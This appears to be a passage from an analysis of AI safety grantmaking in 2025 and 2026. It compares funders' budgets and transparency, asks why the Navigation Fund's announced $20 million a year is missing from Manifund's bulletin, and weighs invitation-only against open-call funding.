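| | AI safety money, 2025 / expected 2026 | Who decides | Can anyone apply? | Published grants |
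|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Navigation Fund | None documented | Staff and board | No | Online database; tax returns list mostly intermediaries |
| Coefficient Giving | $409M / $1B | Staff, who advise the donors | To some programs | Database, with large omissions |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 / $250M | Its own small team | No | No list of its AI grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M / $200M | Donors, on staff advice | Only during occasional calls | Few details |
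| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M / $64M | Donors, with outside recommenders | Yes | List of recommended grants |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M / $4M | Full-time staff | Yes, at any time | None yet |

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In August 2026, the Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made small grants since 2017. The 2025 figure is for the Long-Term Future Fund. Manifund also expects $100 million each from Macroscopic Ventures, which gave $30 million in 2025, and the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors.

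Many of these figures are Manifund's best guesses. Coefficient's billion is for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, so less than that will go to AI. Manifund based its Longview figure on a target in hiring materials that Longview has since removed. Three months earlier, the expected figure was $350 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund predicted that its main 2026 round would distribute $14 million to $28 million, but it recommended $63 million.

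Even the largest public database, Coefficient's, omits a $160 million grant to Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. So the Fund is not unusual in being hard to track, although Coefficient has at least announced its missing grants elsewhere.

The field also depends less on one funder now, though the change may be smaller than the table suggests. Coefficient's share of the money falls from 72 percent in 2025 to an expected 54 percent in 2026. But the same few people pay for several of the other funds. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and Tallinn the rest. Both also support Lightcone Commons, a new platform that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. McCaleb would have been a more independent source of money.

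Much of the new money comes from AI companies. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in charitable assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would provide about $40 billion across all causes, the figure in the headline. Anthropic went public in November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity.

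That makes the field vulnerable to a fall in AI companies' value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI. Some funders may also have a conflict of interest. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, for example, lists early investments in Anthropic. Coefficient and Good Ventures try to avoid such conflicts by donating their equity in AI companies, by default, to the Against Malaria Foundation.

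The Fund's endowment came from cryptocurrency, so it could be a useful exception. How much protection it would offer depends on how the Fund has since invested the money, which is unknown. An ordinary portfolio of American shares would also lose value in an AI crash.

### Why the Fund is missing from the bulletin's table

Manifund lists the Fund separately, among the funders it did not include. According to the entry, the announced $20 million a year for AI safety "seems to have not materialized". The $20 million figure may come from Weisser's headline.

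A funder can be left out of the table and still give. The same list includes the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, which made $7.1 million in grants in 2025. It also includes Nvidia, which has promised $250 million worth of computing power for research on AI safety and security in Britain. The bulletin relies largely on public information, so its compiler could easily have missed payments through a donor-advised fund.

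The Navigation Fund's absence from the table is stronger evidence against a program of $20 million a year than against a few small grants, because Manifund would have been less likely to miss a large program. Manifund was able to estimate that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $15 million in 2025, even though that funder has about one employee and only a placeholder website. However, Manifund knows that funder unusually well because some of its grants go through Manifund's platform.

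The bulletin also briefly describes McCaleb's Astera Institute as primarily backing Simplex, a research group that studies how neural networks represent the world, partly to make AI safer. It gives no amount, but McCaleb's current support for AI safety may well come mainly through Astera.

### How much difference would $20 million a year have made?

If the Fund had given $20 million to AI safety in 2025, that would have equaled 3.5 percent of the $566 million in the bulletin and made the Fund roughly the fifth-largest funder there, behind Coefficient, Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic. The same sum in 2026 would equal 1.1 percent of the expected $1.85 billion and put the Fund in about ninth place, level with Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt.

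The totals count some money twice. For example, Coefficient gave a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes grants of its own, and both appear in the bulletin. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture. Even if a fifth of each total were double counting, the Fund's $20 million would equal 4.4 percent of the corrected total for 2025 and 1.4 percent for 2026. Including Coefficient's spending on other risks could inflate the 2026 total more. If only half of its $1 billion went to AI, the 2026 total would fall to about $1.35 billion without any correction for double counting, and the $20 million would equal 1.5 percent of it.

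The plan would have mattered more to groups that Coefficient would not support. The other funders in the bulletin gave about $157 million in 2025, so $20 million would have increased that by 13 percent. For 2026 the increase would be just over 2 percent. The Fund could have made the most difference with this sum in 2024 and 2025, when fewer donors were active and some good groups had no other source of funding.

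A small funder can still be important to the people it supports. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 to an individual or a new project. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens. The Navigation Fund could have made 400 grants a year averaging $50,000 with its $20 million, but it would have needed many more staff to choose them.

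### Is invitation-only funding a good idea?

Like the Fund, many large AI safety funders find most of their grantees themselves. Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals, and Astralis doesn't take unsolicited requests. This policy can save applicants time. In a 2026 open call run by grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, 581 applicants competed for $1 million and 33 received money. If each application had taken five hours, the 548 unsuccessful applicants would have spent a total of 2,740 hours.

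Funders also need people to evaluate applications. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, explains in *Grantmaking* that it considers only researchers whom experts have nominated, because it has limited capacity to evaluate them. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announced the $1 million round, says the whole field has this problem and that billions of dollars will likely arrive without enough grantmakers to distribute them well, especially to small projects. Lightcone Commons points out that applicants have a reason to oversell themselves, so an evaluator who reads hundreds of pitches may not learn much from them.

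But an open call also finds people whom the funder would never have invited. Reviewers in the grantmaking.ai round endorsed 91 projects, nearly three times as many as the round could fund. The 58 or so that went unfunded still became known to people who might help them later. Todd thought that even Open Philanthropy, with its large expert staff, could easily miss new organizations that needed less than $250,000. A small staff would presumably miss more.

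The time applicants spend depends mostly on the length of the form. BlueDot's application for grants of up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes, and decisions take five days on average. With a 15-minute form, the 548 unsuccessful applicants would have spent 137 hours in total instead of 2,740. A funder can also take open applications on one subject at a time. In the autumn of 2026, Astralis and Macroscopic offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China could make AI safer. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* promised an initial application of under an hour and a final decision within eight weeks.

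Lightcone Commons combines the two approaches. Anyone can apply, and its evaluators can also recommend groups that haven't applied. This gives unknown groups a chance without requiring well-known ones to fill out a form, but Lightcone Commons still needs enough good evaluators.

Invitation-only funding works best when staff know a field well enough to notice promising people early. The Fund apparently had no AI safety specialist, so the policy would have been much riskier in that field. An open call with a short form would have been a sensible substitute. Longview Philanthropy, for example, asked for proposals of only two to five paragraphs for the applied projects in the 2025 digital sentience call.
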